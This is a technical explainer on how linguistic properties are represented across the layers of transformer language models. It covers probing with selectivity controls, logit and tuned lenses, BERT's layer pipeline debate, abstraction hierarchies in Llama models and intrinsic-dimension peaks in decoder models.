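# Abstract and surface representations across the layers of transformer language models

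## Layers, hidden states and how a layer profile is measured

A transformer language model is a neural network that passes a text through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Each layer updates the model's internal description of the text. Researchers can copy this description at any layer and test whether it contains information such as which words are in the sentence, what language they are in, what the sentence is about, and who does what to whom. Repeating the same measurement at every layer gives a curve called the layer profile.

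In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the main method, Belinkov (2021) cites earlier findings that lower layers of language models mainly represent local features of a text and higher layers global ones. Researchers can also use layer profiles to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, which has been trained further on chosen examples. A difference between the two profiles indicates at which depth fine-tuning changed something.

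### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and that of the multilingual model BLOOM has more than 250,000. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. At this point "bear" has the same vector whether it means the animal or "carry".

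Each layer has two parts. Attention computes, for every position in the text, how much weight to give to other positions, and brings in a weighted mix of information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as a sum, here slightly simplified:

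state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is the hidden state. After layer 20, the hidden state equals the original token vector plus forty additions, two per layer. A surface fact in the original vector therefore stays in the sum until a later addition cancels or outweighs it, and profiles usually show a property gradually becoming easier or harder to read.

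After the last layer, an output matrix (the unembedding) turns the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores are converted into probabilities. Standard training compares only these probabilities with the actual next token, so the last layer is the only one with a target of its own. Because that target is a specific token, the final state has to reflect a choice of language, spelling and inflection. After "The lawyer called the", for example, it has to favour "banker" over "bankers" and over the German "Bankier". Surface information can therefore become prominent again near the output, although it now concerns the next token rather than the current one.

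The description so far applies to decoders, such as the GPT models, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In an encoder, such as BERT, each token can attend to the whole sentence. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, explains the difference by the training task, since BERT has to restore randomly masked words using context on both sides, while GPT has to continue a text. In "The bear market ended", BERT's hidden state for "bear" can draw on "market", but a decoder's cannot at any layer, so the financial sense can appear only at "market" or later. An experimenter who reads a decoder's hidden state one token too early will therefore miss a property that appears at the next token.

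### Surface and abstract

A surface representation carries information about form, while an abstract one carries information that stays the same when the form changes. The sentence "The lawyer called the banker" can be paraphrased as "The banker got a phone call from the lawyer", translated into German as "Der Anwalt rief den Bankier an", or shuffled into "banker the called lawyer the".

| Fact about the original | Paraphrase | Translation | Shuffled copy |
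|---|---|---|---|
| Which words occur | in part | lost | kept |
| Number of words (five) | lost | lost | kept |
| Lawyer named before banker | lost | kept | lost |
| Language is English | kept | lost | kept |
| "Lawyer" is the grammatical subject | lost | kept | lost |
| Topic is a call between two professionals | kept | kept | mostly kept |
| The lawyer made the call | kept | kept | lost |

No single alteration separates abstract facts about a text from surface ones. Paraphrasing preserves the language of the text and shuffling preserves its list of words, so either test alone would count a surface fact as abstract. Grammatical role lies in between, since it survives a change of vocabulary or language but not every rewording. A sentence can also be grammatical without making sense. Li cites the linguist Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is well formed but meaningless,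 whereas the same words in reverse order are not even well formed. Two studies can therefore place "abstract" information at different depths because they altered different things.

"Abstract" here describes how a model represents a word, whether or not the word is an abstract noun. A model can represent "hammer" abstractly, in a form that "Hammer" in a German text shares, and "justice" superficially, as a string of letters. Psychologists separately collect ratings of concreteness, on which "hammer" scores high and "justice" low. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, use such ratings as one of many properties to look for in a model.

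### Probes and selectivity

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that a researcher trains to predict one property from hidden states, while the language model stays fixed. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant and picks the most likely label. The researcher runs one set of texts through the language model, trains a separate probe at each layer and scores each probe on examples it was not trained on.

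Belinkov uses the invented example of a probe that scores 87.8 at predicting word class (noun, verb and so on) to ask what such a score should be compared with. One baseline is the score from always guessing the most common class. Another is the score of a probe on a network with random weights, which can be high. A probe can also score well by memorising words. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, it can learn to pair "walk" with "verb" without any information about the role of "walk" in its sentence, in which case its score reflects word identity, a surface property.

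Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise labels. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the score on the true labels minus the score on the control task. They tested probes on ELMo, a predecessor of BERT with recurrent layers instead of attention. A linear probe for word class scored 97.2 per cent on the true labels and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so nearly all of its accuracy on the true labels could have come from memorisation.

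The control also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input. Consistent with this, the control score fell by 6.0 points from the first layer to the second, which accounts for the whole gain in selectivity. A rising selectivity profile may therefore mean that a property is becoming clearer, or only that the words are becoming harder to recognise. Having separate curves for the probe's accuracy and its control score helps to distinguish these cases.

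"Selectivity" also covers more than one control. Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled human ratings among words and tested each probe on words that were not in its training data, so memorising labels could not help. They measured performance by R², which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. On shuffled ratings, their probes scored between −0.58 and −0.01. Subtracting these negative scores from the scores on real ratings raises selectivity, so the values are not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's. The right control also depends on the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the likely shortcut was a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one of the controls assigned random labels by position.

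*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that hidden states hold nothing useful for a random task. One probe in the paper scored 74.48 per cent on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real word classes, although other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective of the probes compared. The objection has force because hidden states do hold word identity, and selectivity is best read as a correction for one known shortcut. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences.

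### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens needs no labels. It applies the model's output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting all later additions to the residual stream to zero. Barez and colleagues illustrate the result with a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the top twenty tokens at layer 6, rise with each layer and rank first only at the end.

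The logit lens assumes that middle layers encode information in the same format as the last one. This works reasonably well for GPT-2. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, which could be mistaken for evidence that surface information dominates half the network. The lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 or 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

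The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects each layer's hidden state with a matrix and a constant before the output step. The correction is trained to match the model's own final probabilities rather than the true next token, so training does little to teach it facts that the model lacks. Its bias and prediction error are both well below those of the logit lens. The corrections also work on fine-tuned models. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. On general text, the lens's mismatch with Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations it was not significantly higher.

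The tuned lens's correction aims at the final output, so it can hide the steps in between. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does. They also describe a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect the final states at that position and later ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were most informative between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth. Readings from earlier layers were noise, and those from later layers showed little beyond the upcoming output.

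A lens profile shows where a next-token prediction forms across the layers, and a probe profile tracks a property the researcher chose in advance. Other methods don't depend on next-token predictions or a preselected property. Intrinsic dimension counts the independent directions in which hidden states vary locally. CKA measures how similarly two sets of hidden states arrange the same inputs. A sparse autoencoder represents a hidden state using a few features from a large learned dictionary.

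### Readable information and used information

A high probe score means that information can be read from a layer, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the output. In amnesic probing, they remove the component of the hidden state along the direction a probe uses to read the property, then check whether the model's output gets worse. Belinkov reports mixed results from such interventions. In a 2018 experiment, using a probe to adjust hidden states improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement. In the 2021 study that introduced amnesic probing, removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily reduce performance much.

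The mismatch can vary with depth, so it directly affects layer profiles. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although a probe could hardly read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the hidden states at those positions, but they had no influence on the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that scored at least 0.999 at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, and warns that this does not make the layers causally equivalent. Neither result comes from an ordinary text model, but the reasoning is not specific to images.

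An intervention that removes information may also damage neighbouring information, which exaggerates the effect. If the intervention has no effect, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Peak and centre of mass

Models differ in their number of layers, so studies often divide a layer's number by the total to get its relative depth. Layer 16 of 24 and layer 32 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.67. Matching layers this way assumes that they do comparable work.

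Take a base model with six layers and a probe for some abstract property:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score above the lowest | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The peak is layer 4, at relative depth 0.67. The centre of mass, in the form that Tikhomirova and Wulff use, is the average relative depth, with each layer weighted by its score minus the lowest layer score. The weights in the bottom row add up to 2.1, and the products of each weight and its relative depth add up to 1.43, so the centre of mass is 1.43 / 2.1 = 0.68. Without subtracting the lowest score, a property that is easy to read at every layer would have a centre of mass close to 0.58, the unweighted average depth of the six layers, almost regardless of the shape of its curve.

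Here the two summaries agree because the curve is nearly symmetrical around its peak. They differ when the curve stays high on one side of the peak. With scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the peak is at layer 2 (0.33) and the centre of mass is at 0.65. If the last score rises to 0.71, perhaps by chance in the choice of test sentences, the peak jumps to 1.00 but the centre of mass moves only to 0.67. The peak is therefore an unreliable measure for flat profiles, including when a base model is compared with its fine-tuned version.

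The centre of mass is misleading in other cases too. If six successive layers score 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the centre is at 0.58, between the two layers where the property is hardest to read. The centre also ignores the size of the differences between layers, so a curve that varies between 0.70 and 0.71 can have the same centre as one that climbs from 0.1 to 0.7. Readers therefore need the scores as well, to judge whether there is a rise worth locating.

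## BERT: from word class to coreference

Language-processing software often worked as a pipeline. One program marked the class of each word, the next worked out the grammatical structure, and later ones found names, assigned semantic roles (who did what to whom) and linked expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). In 2019, two papers at the same conference reported that the layers of BERT analyse a sentence in a similar order, which the model had learned through training alone. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) noted that researchers widely accepted this picture, but it argued that the evidence was inconclusive.

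### Eight tasks and two measures of depth

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained a probe to predict a label for one or two stretches of text from a sentence. They used eight tasks and summarised the depth of each with two numbers, shown here for the 24-layer BERT-large.

| Task | Example of what the probe predicts | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
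|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | "called" is a verb | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Phrase type | "the banker" is a noun phrase | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Dependency | "banker" is the object of "called" | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Named entity | "Pierre Vinken" is a person | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Semantic role | "the lawyer" is the one who calls | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Coreference | "she" refers to "the lawyer" | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Semantic proto-role | the lawyer acts on purpose | 9.9 | 12.7 |
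| Relation | "fire" is the cause of "smoke" | 9.4 | 12.8 |

The centre of gravity comes from a probe that reads a weighted mixture of all the layers, from the input vectors (layer 0) to layer 24. Training sets the weights along with the rest of the probe. If s(ℓ) is the weight on layer ℓ and the weights add up to 1, then

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

Equal weights on every layer would give 12, and all eight values lie within four layers of that.

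For the expected layer, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. The first could read only layer 0, the second layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full stack. The gain Δ(ℓ) is the score of the probe that reads up to layer ℓ minus the score of the one before it, and

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

The centre of mass, by contrast, scores each layer on its own.

Suppose a probe on a four-layer model scores 60 using only the input vectors, then 80, 84, 88 and 90 as it gains access to each layer. The gains are 20, 4, 4 and 2, so the expected layer is (20 + 8 + 12 + 8) / 30 = 1.6. The probe with access to all layers might put weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25 on layers 0 to 4, for a centre of gravity of 2.7. The expected layer is lower because the first layer is enough to get the easy examples right, and later layers count only for the further improvement they bring. A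 later layer that holds the same information in a clearer form adds little to the score but can still receive a large weight.

The same thing happens in BERT-large. Tenney and colleagues found the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 and the largest weights in layers 9 to 20. The two measures differ by more than eight layers for word class, but by less than three for proto-roles, where the score keeps improving into the late layers.

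The order of the tasks also depends on the measure. Ranking them by expected layer puts word class first and the three tasks that depend most on meaning last, roughly as in a pipeline, although named entities come before dependencies. Ranking them by centre of gravity puts proto-roles and relations before phrase type.

Single sentences can depart from the sequence too. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes identified "toronto" as the target of the action by layer 2 or 3. The entity label changed from a place to an organisation, here a sports team, only between layers 3 and 7. The semantic role was settled before the entity type, and Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT can use high-level information to revise low-level decisions.

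### Surface, syntactic and semantic tasks

In the second paper, *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) studied whole sentences. They trained a separate probe at each of the 12 layers of BERT-base, using the hidden state of the marker that BERT places at the start of each text. Their ten tasks came from an existing test collection that sorts them into surface, syntactic and semantic groups.

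| Group | Task | Best layer | Score there | Score at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Surface | Which words occur | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level phrases | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Syntactic | Two adjacent words swapped | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Semantic | Subject singular or plural | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
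| Semantic | Object singular or plural | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Semantic | Tense | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Semantic | Two joined clauses swapped | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Semantic | Noun or verb replaced at random | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded from this that surface information is at the bottom, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. The evidence for the first part is clear. The score for sentence length falls 27 points between layer 3 and layer 12, where it is 21 points below the score for a copy of BERT with random weights. Training therefore makes length harder to read in the late layers, and Jawahar and colleagues suggest that the model stores more complex information in its place. The presence of particular words is also hard to read at layer 1 (24.9), probably because the marker at the start has had only one layer to collect information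 from the rest of the sentence.

The division between syntax and semantics is much less clear. Four of the five semantic tasks peak at layers 6 to 9, where the syntactic ones also peak, and only detecting a randomly replaced word peaks at the top. The labels are also debatable, since tense and subject number are arguably matters of grammar, as Niu and colleagues agreed when a reviewer raised the point. In another experiment, Jawahar and colleagues found some syntax at the very bottom. When they grouped short stretches of text by the similarity of their hidden states, the groups matched phrase types best at layer 1 (0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1) and only half as well at layer 12 (0.19).

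### Closer tests of the order

To measure the overlap, Niu and colleagues ranked the ten tasks by best layer and compared the ranking with the order surface, syntactic, semantic. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. τ was 0.596 over all ten tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks. A second method, which assigned every task to a different layer, gave 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them. Ranking by best layer is also fragile, since the tense scores differ by no more than 0.3 points from layer 6 to layer 11.

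Niu and colleagues' verdict on Tenney and colleagues is more mixed. The centre of gravity hardly follows the pipeline order (a correlation of 0.319, which could easily be chance), but the expected layer follows it closely (0.933). Niu and colleagues object that the expected layer reflects how spread out the gains are, rather than where a task is located. In the three tasks that come last, the gains are spread over the whole network. Perfectly even gains over 24 layers would give an expected layer of 12.5, so a task can look "later" than word class merely because its gains are less concentrated at the start. Every task has its largest single gain within the first four layers, and six of the eight have it at layer 1, so by that measure there is no pipeline.

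They also call averaging layer numbers a statistical fallacy, because the numbers give only an order. That criticism would apply equally to the centre of mass, and it is less serious than the one about spread. An average over layers is a usable summary when the profile has one clear hump, but the profiles for the semantic tasks here do not have one.

Niu and colleagues also tested the order with GridLoc, a probe that learns which layers and words to draw on, where the selection can differ for each sentence. They ran it from 20 random starting points and recorded 30 rounds of training each time. Agreement with the pipeline was again moderate over all the tasks (0.503) and weak without the surface ones (0.134). The layer the probe drew on most varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers for tense. The choice of word was much steadier. At nearly every layer, the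 probe drew on the verb for tense and on the swapped words themselves for word swaps. Tree depth was the exception. For that task the probe drew on prepositions at about layer 3 and nouns at about layer 7, although both belong to the same stage of a pipeline.

Part of the apparent order may come from context length, the number of tokens that a prediction has to span. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the findings of Tenney and colleagues on BERT-base with seven of the eight tasks, leaving out word class. They then sorted the examples by context length. At every length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities, but dependencies appear to come later if the test set contains only long dependencies (nine tokens or more) and short names (three to five). By changing the mix of lengths, Slobodkin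 and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks. Length can therefore reverse the order of particular pairs, though it does not explain the whole ranking.

The agreement test of Jawahar and colleagues shows the same influence within a single task. Their probe predicted whether a hidden verb was singular or plural. With no misleading noun between subject and verb, layer 4 scored 94.4 and layer 8 scored 95.7. With one such noun, layer 4 scored 53.0 and layer 8 scored 75.7, so linking the verb to a more distant subject takes more layers.

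The finding that surface properties appear in early layers has held up best. Other methods also support a looser claim that grammar tends to come before meaning. Li fitted a statistical model to the hidden states of ordinary text at each layer of BERT and two related models, then measured how improbable the hidden states of odd sentences were. Grammatical errors raised this measure at earlier layers than errors of meaning did. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, had BERT fill in masked words from each layer instead of training a probe. They found the familiar order again, but at different layers for different classes of word. The tendency therefore holds on some tests, but it is too loose to assign a stage of analysis to a particular layer.

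### The order in larger decoder models

BERT is a small encoder by current standards, and its profile may not carry over to decoders. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) looked for a similar progression in two of Meta's Llama models, Llama-3.2-3b with 28 layers and Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct with 80. He fed them short texts and trained linear classifiers and regressions at each layer. Bogdan calls a property more abstract the more things it relates to one another, which is a different scale from syntax to semantics.

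The simplest texts named one object, as in "An apple", and the classifier had to predict features such as whether the object is edible. The texts at the next level paired two things. One set used human ratings of how likely an object is to be found in a scene. For another, the classifier had to predict whether an animal would eat a food, with training on herbivores and testing on carnivores or the reverse. The third level used analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". In the hard version, the false examples swapped only the last two nouns, so the classifier had to compare the two halves to succeed.

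| Property, in Llama-3.2-3b | Layers where it peaks | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Features of one object | 2–7 | 0.07–0.25 |
| Relation between two items | 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Analogy between two pairs | 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |

In the small model the order is as expected, although the step from relations to analogies is slight. However, the number of words rises with the level of abstraction, so context length could produce the same order. Bogdan's next experiment makes this a serious possibility. He added about 100 words of unrelated filler after the short text and read the hidden state at the last word of the filler. The classifiers still scored well above chance, but the peaks moved to deeper layers, even though filler doesn't make the question of whether a church and an organ are related any more abstract. Bogdan therefore suggests that deep layers may compress earlier text broadly,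 without any meaningful abstraction.

It is also unclear where syntax belongs on the scale, because Bogdan's few tests of grammar were inconclusive. The difference between past, present and future tense was clearest at layers 3 to 5, alongside the features of single objects, while the difference between simple and perfect tenses became clearer up to layer 14 and stayed equally clear through the last layer.

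The larger model departs from a steady progression. Relations and analogies are both easiest to read at layers 12 to 16 (a relative depth of 0.15 to 0.20) and again at layers 25 to 33 (0.31 to 0.41), and harder to read in between. For the texts with filler, the clearest layers are around layer 35, close to the second peak. Bogdan offers two explanations and calls both speculative. The model may contain two hierarchies, one for the phrase at hand and one for the wider context, or it may later update its initial representation of the phrase with information from further away.

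A second irregularity is that, in the later half of the large model, attention's additions to the residual stream alternate from layer to layer between expressing these properties strongly and weakly. The same layers tend to be strong or weak across experiments (an average correlation of 0.31, against 0.06 in the small model).

Bogdan attributes both patterns to scale, but the two models may also differ in fine-tuning. Llama-3.3 exists only in an instruction-tuned version, while the small model isn't labeled as instruction-tuned. Separating the two explanations would require running the same tests on a base model and its instruction-tuned version at equal depth.

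## Intrinsic dimension and embedding quality in the middle layers

How probe accuracy varies across layers depends on the task, but intrinsic dimension can be measured without one because it depends only on how the hidden states of many texts lie relative to one another. In several decoder models, it peaks in the middle layers, at about the depth where probes become worse at recovering sentence length and good at detecting scrambled grammar. Researchers disagree on whether meaning is clearest at this peak or in the dip after it. However, matrix-based entropy, another measure of spread, falls in the middle layers of the same kind of model.

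### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

A hidden state in a model with 7 billion parameters is typically a list of 4,096 numbers, but these numbers do not vary freely. The intrinsic dimension of a set of hidden states is the smallest number of coordinates that describes them with little loss. In the same sense, a crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because two coordinates are enough to locate a point on the sheet, even though locating a point in the room takes three.

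Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. The number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r² on a sheet, r³ in a solid and r^d in d dimensions. To contain twice as many points, a circle on a sheet must be 1.41 times as wide, but a ball in 20 dimensions only 1.035 times as wide. In high dimensions, a point's successive neighbours are therefore at almost the same distance from it.

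The two-neighbour estimator uses the ratio μ between the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour and the distance to its nearest. If the points are about equally dense within that small region, μ follows the distribution

p(μ) = d · μ^(−d−1), for μ of at least 1

and the average of log μ is 1/d. The best estimate is therefore

d = 1 / (average of log μ)

If the average is 0.05, the second neighbour is typically about 5 per cent farther away than the first, and the dimension is 20. An average of 0.5 would give a dimension of 2.

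Two neighbours cover a very small region, where noise can distort the estimate. Under a microscope, even a sheet of paper has thickness and looks three-dimensional. GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, compares the distance to the 2k-th neighbour with the distance to the k-th. Researchers can then vary k and look for a range in which the estimate hardly changes. The ratio now follows

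f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k,k) · μ^(d(2k−1)+1))

where B, the beta function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. With k = 1, this is the two-neighbour distribution. For larger k, a computer searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely.

### A peak in five decoder models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024; ICLR 2025), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues applied GRIDE to OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. All five are decoders with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They took texts from a collection of novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, which includes web pages, code and research papers. From each source, they drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) and split them into five sets. They kept only the hidden state of the last token, because only the last position in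 a decoder has access to the whole sequence.

The estimates are in the tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models, the dimension starts to rise at about layer 6 or 7 (a relative depth of about 0.2) and is mostly back down by layer 20 (about 0.6). In OPT, the peak runs from about layer 17 to layer 23 (0.53 to 0.72). All five models have another peak near the output, which is usually lower than the middle one but is as high in OLMo. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results for Pythia and OPT, and a smaller and a larger Pythia model also have the middle peak.

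To test whether the peak depends on language processing, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each collection before cutting it into sequences. Shuffling keeps the word frequencies but destroys grammar and coherence. On the shuffled text, the dimension stayed low at every layer. They also examined versions of Pythia saved at different points in training. The untrained model had no peak. As training continued, the dimension grew at every layer and the peak became sharper.

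The architecture is the same throughout training, so it cannot produce the peak by itself. The shuffling result is less specific about the cause, because shuffled text lacks grammar, coherence and predictability, and the loss of any of them could flatten the profile.

The choice of texts also affects the estimates. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) studied this in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, using sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that each ended in a noun, with between 1 and 10,000 different nouns per set. Hidden states of the same noun form clusters, so with 100 passages per noun and a k of 16, all the neighbours can belong to one noun. The estimate then describes how context changes the hidden state of a single word. With a k of 512, most neighbours have to come from other nouns, and the estimate describes the spread of the vocabulary.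 The change begins when the number of different nouns reaches the number of passages divided by k, which is about 78 nouns for a k of 128.

This effect can reverse a comparison. In Qwen3-8B, nouns at first seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each class, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

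The middle peak is fairly stable across their sets and values of k. At the changeover, however, a sharper peak appears in the late layers. Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact. Cheng and colleagues' late peaks could have a similar origin, since ordinary text mixes very common last words with rare ones, but neither paper tests this.

Osman and colleagues also cite *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), which raises the more basic objection that common estimators do not track the true dimension of hidden states. If that is right, the profiles still describe how distances between neighbours change with depth, but an estimate of 20 does not mean that the hidden states vary along 20 directions.

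### Information imbalance between layers

Two layers can have the same dimension and still arrange texts in completely different ways. To compare the arrangements, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance. For each text, they found its nearest neighbour in one set of hidden states, A, and looked up how near the same neighbour was in another set, B. A rank of 1 means that it is still the nearest. For N texts,

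Δ(A→B) = (2 / N²) · (sum of the N ranks)

With 100 texts, if every text's nearest neighbour in A is also its nearest in B, the ranks add up to 100 and Δ is 2 · 100 / 10,000 = 0.02. If the neighbours in B are random, the average rank is about 50, the ranks add up to about 5,000 and Δ is about 1. A low value means closeness in A predicts closeness in B.

Unlike CKA, the measure is asymmetric. Suppose A arranges texts by topic and last word, and B arranges them by topic alone. Neighbours in A share a topic, so they are also close in B, and Δ(A→B) is low. Neighbours in B may end in different words and therefore lie far apart in A, so Δ(B→A) is higher.

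In most of the models, Δ from a given layer to the first layer peaks at about the same depth as the intrinsic dimension. Texts that are neighbours in these layers are often far apart in the first layer. The arrangement of texts at the peak also predicts their arrangement in fewer of the layers that follow, which suggests that processing changes soon after the peak.

Cheng and colleagues also compared different models. Values of Δ below 0.1 cluster at pairs of layers where both models are at their peak, so separately trained models arrange the same texts in similar ways in those layers. The arrangements in Pythia and OPT, which have the highest dimensions, predict those in the other models better than the other models' arrangements predict theirs. Some pairs of layers outside the peaks are just as similar, so a high dimension is not necessary for agreement between models.

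### Surface and abstract information at the peak

Cheng and colleagues tested what the hidden states contain at the peak using five of the probing tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used on BERT. They left out the tasks on tense and on subject and object number because probes scored near the maximum at every layer, and those on phrase sequence and tree depth because the results were hard to interpret. Their probe, a small network with one hidden layer, scored at chance when the labels were shuffled, so its accuracy serves as a measure of selectivity.

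| Type | Task | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | Falls sharply from about the start of the peak |
| Surface | Which words occur | Falls early, then tends to rise again after the peak |
| Syntactic | Two adjacent words swapped | Levels off within the peak |
| Semantic | Two joined clauses swapped | Levels off within the peak |
| Semantic | Noun or verb replaced at random | Levels off within the peak |

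OPT is a useful check because its intrinsic dimension peaks later. Its scores for sentence length also fall later, and its syntactic and semantic scores take longer to level off. Cheng and colleagues suggest that word information returns after the peak because the model is preparing to output a specific token.

The syntactic and semantic scores mostly stay level after the peak. The peak therefore marks the depth by which this information has become readable, but later layers hold about as much of it. All three tasks involve detecting whether a sentence has been altered, so a probe could do well on them by detecting a general signal that the text is improbable. Cheng and colleagues' tests on sentiment in film reviews and toxicity in online comments do not have this problem, and linear probes for both also level off within the peak.

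These layers also retain surface information. In Qwen3-8B, Osman and colleagues found that nearly all of a noun's closest neighbours in the early and middle layers were other occurrences of the same noun. In their most varied sets, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers. The identity of the current word therefore still affects how representations are arranged in the middle layers. The word-content probe instead tests whether the words that occurred anywhere in the sentence can be recovered from the last hidden state.

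Cheng and colleagues also asked whether models with a more pronounced peak predict text better. They measured this by average surprisal, the negative log probability of the actual next token, for each of the 15 combinations of model and text collection. Earlier peaks were associated with lower surprisal (a rank correlation of 0.65, p = 0.01). Higher peaks were also associated with lower surprisal, but that correlation of −0.46 could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

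Cheng and colleagues reason that a model that analyses its input early has more layers left for refining its prediction. The evidence for this is weak, because the 15 points come from five models and all the late peaks come from OPT. Changing a layer's dimension, or removing the layer, would test this more directly.

### The peak or the valley after it

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, had earlier placed semantic content in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. Most of their evidence comes from transformers not trained on text. These were ESM-2, which restores missing amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT, which generates images one pixel at a time. They averaged the hidden states of all positions in a sequence and measured intrinsic dimension with the two-neighbour estimator. To test for semantic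 content, they counted how many of a sequence's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class.

In the largest ESM-2 model, the intrinsic dimension rises to about 32 in the first third of the layers, then drops to a long plateau between 5 and 7. Each protein's group consists of distant relatives with similar structures but dissimilar sequences. The share of a protein's neighbours that belong to its group grows smoothly during the peak, reaches about 0.8 on the plateau and falls to about 0.4 in the last layer. In the largest Image GPT model, the dimension also peaks at 32, then falls to 22 at a relative depth of about 0.4. The share of an image's neighbours that show the same kind of object is highest at that depth, at 0.35.

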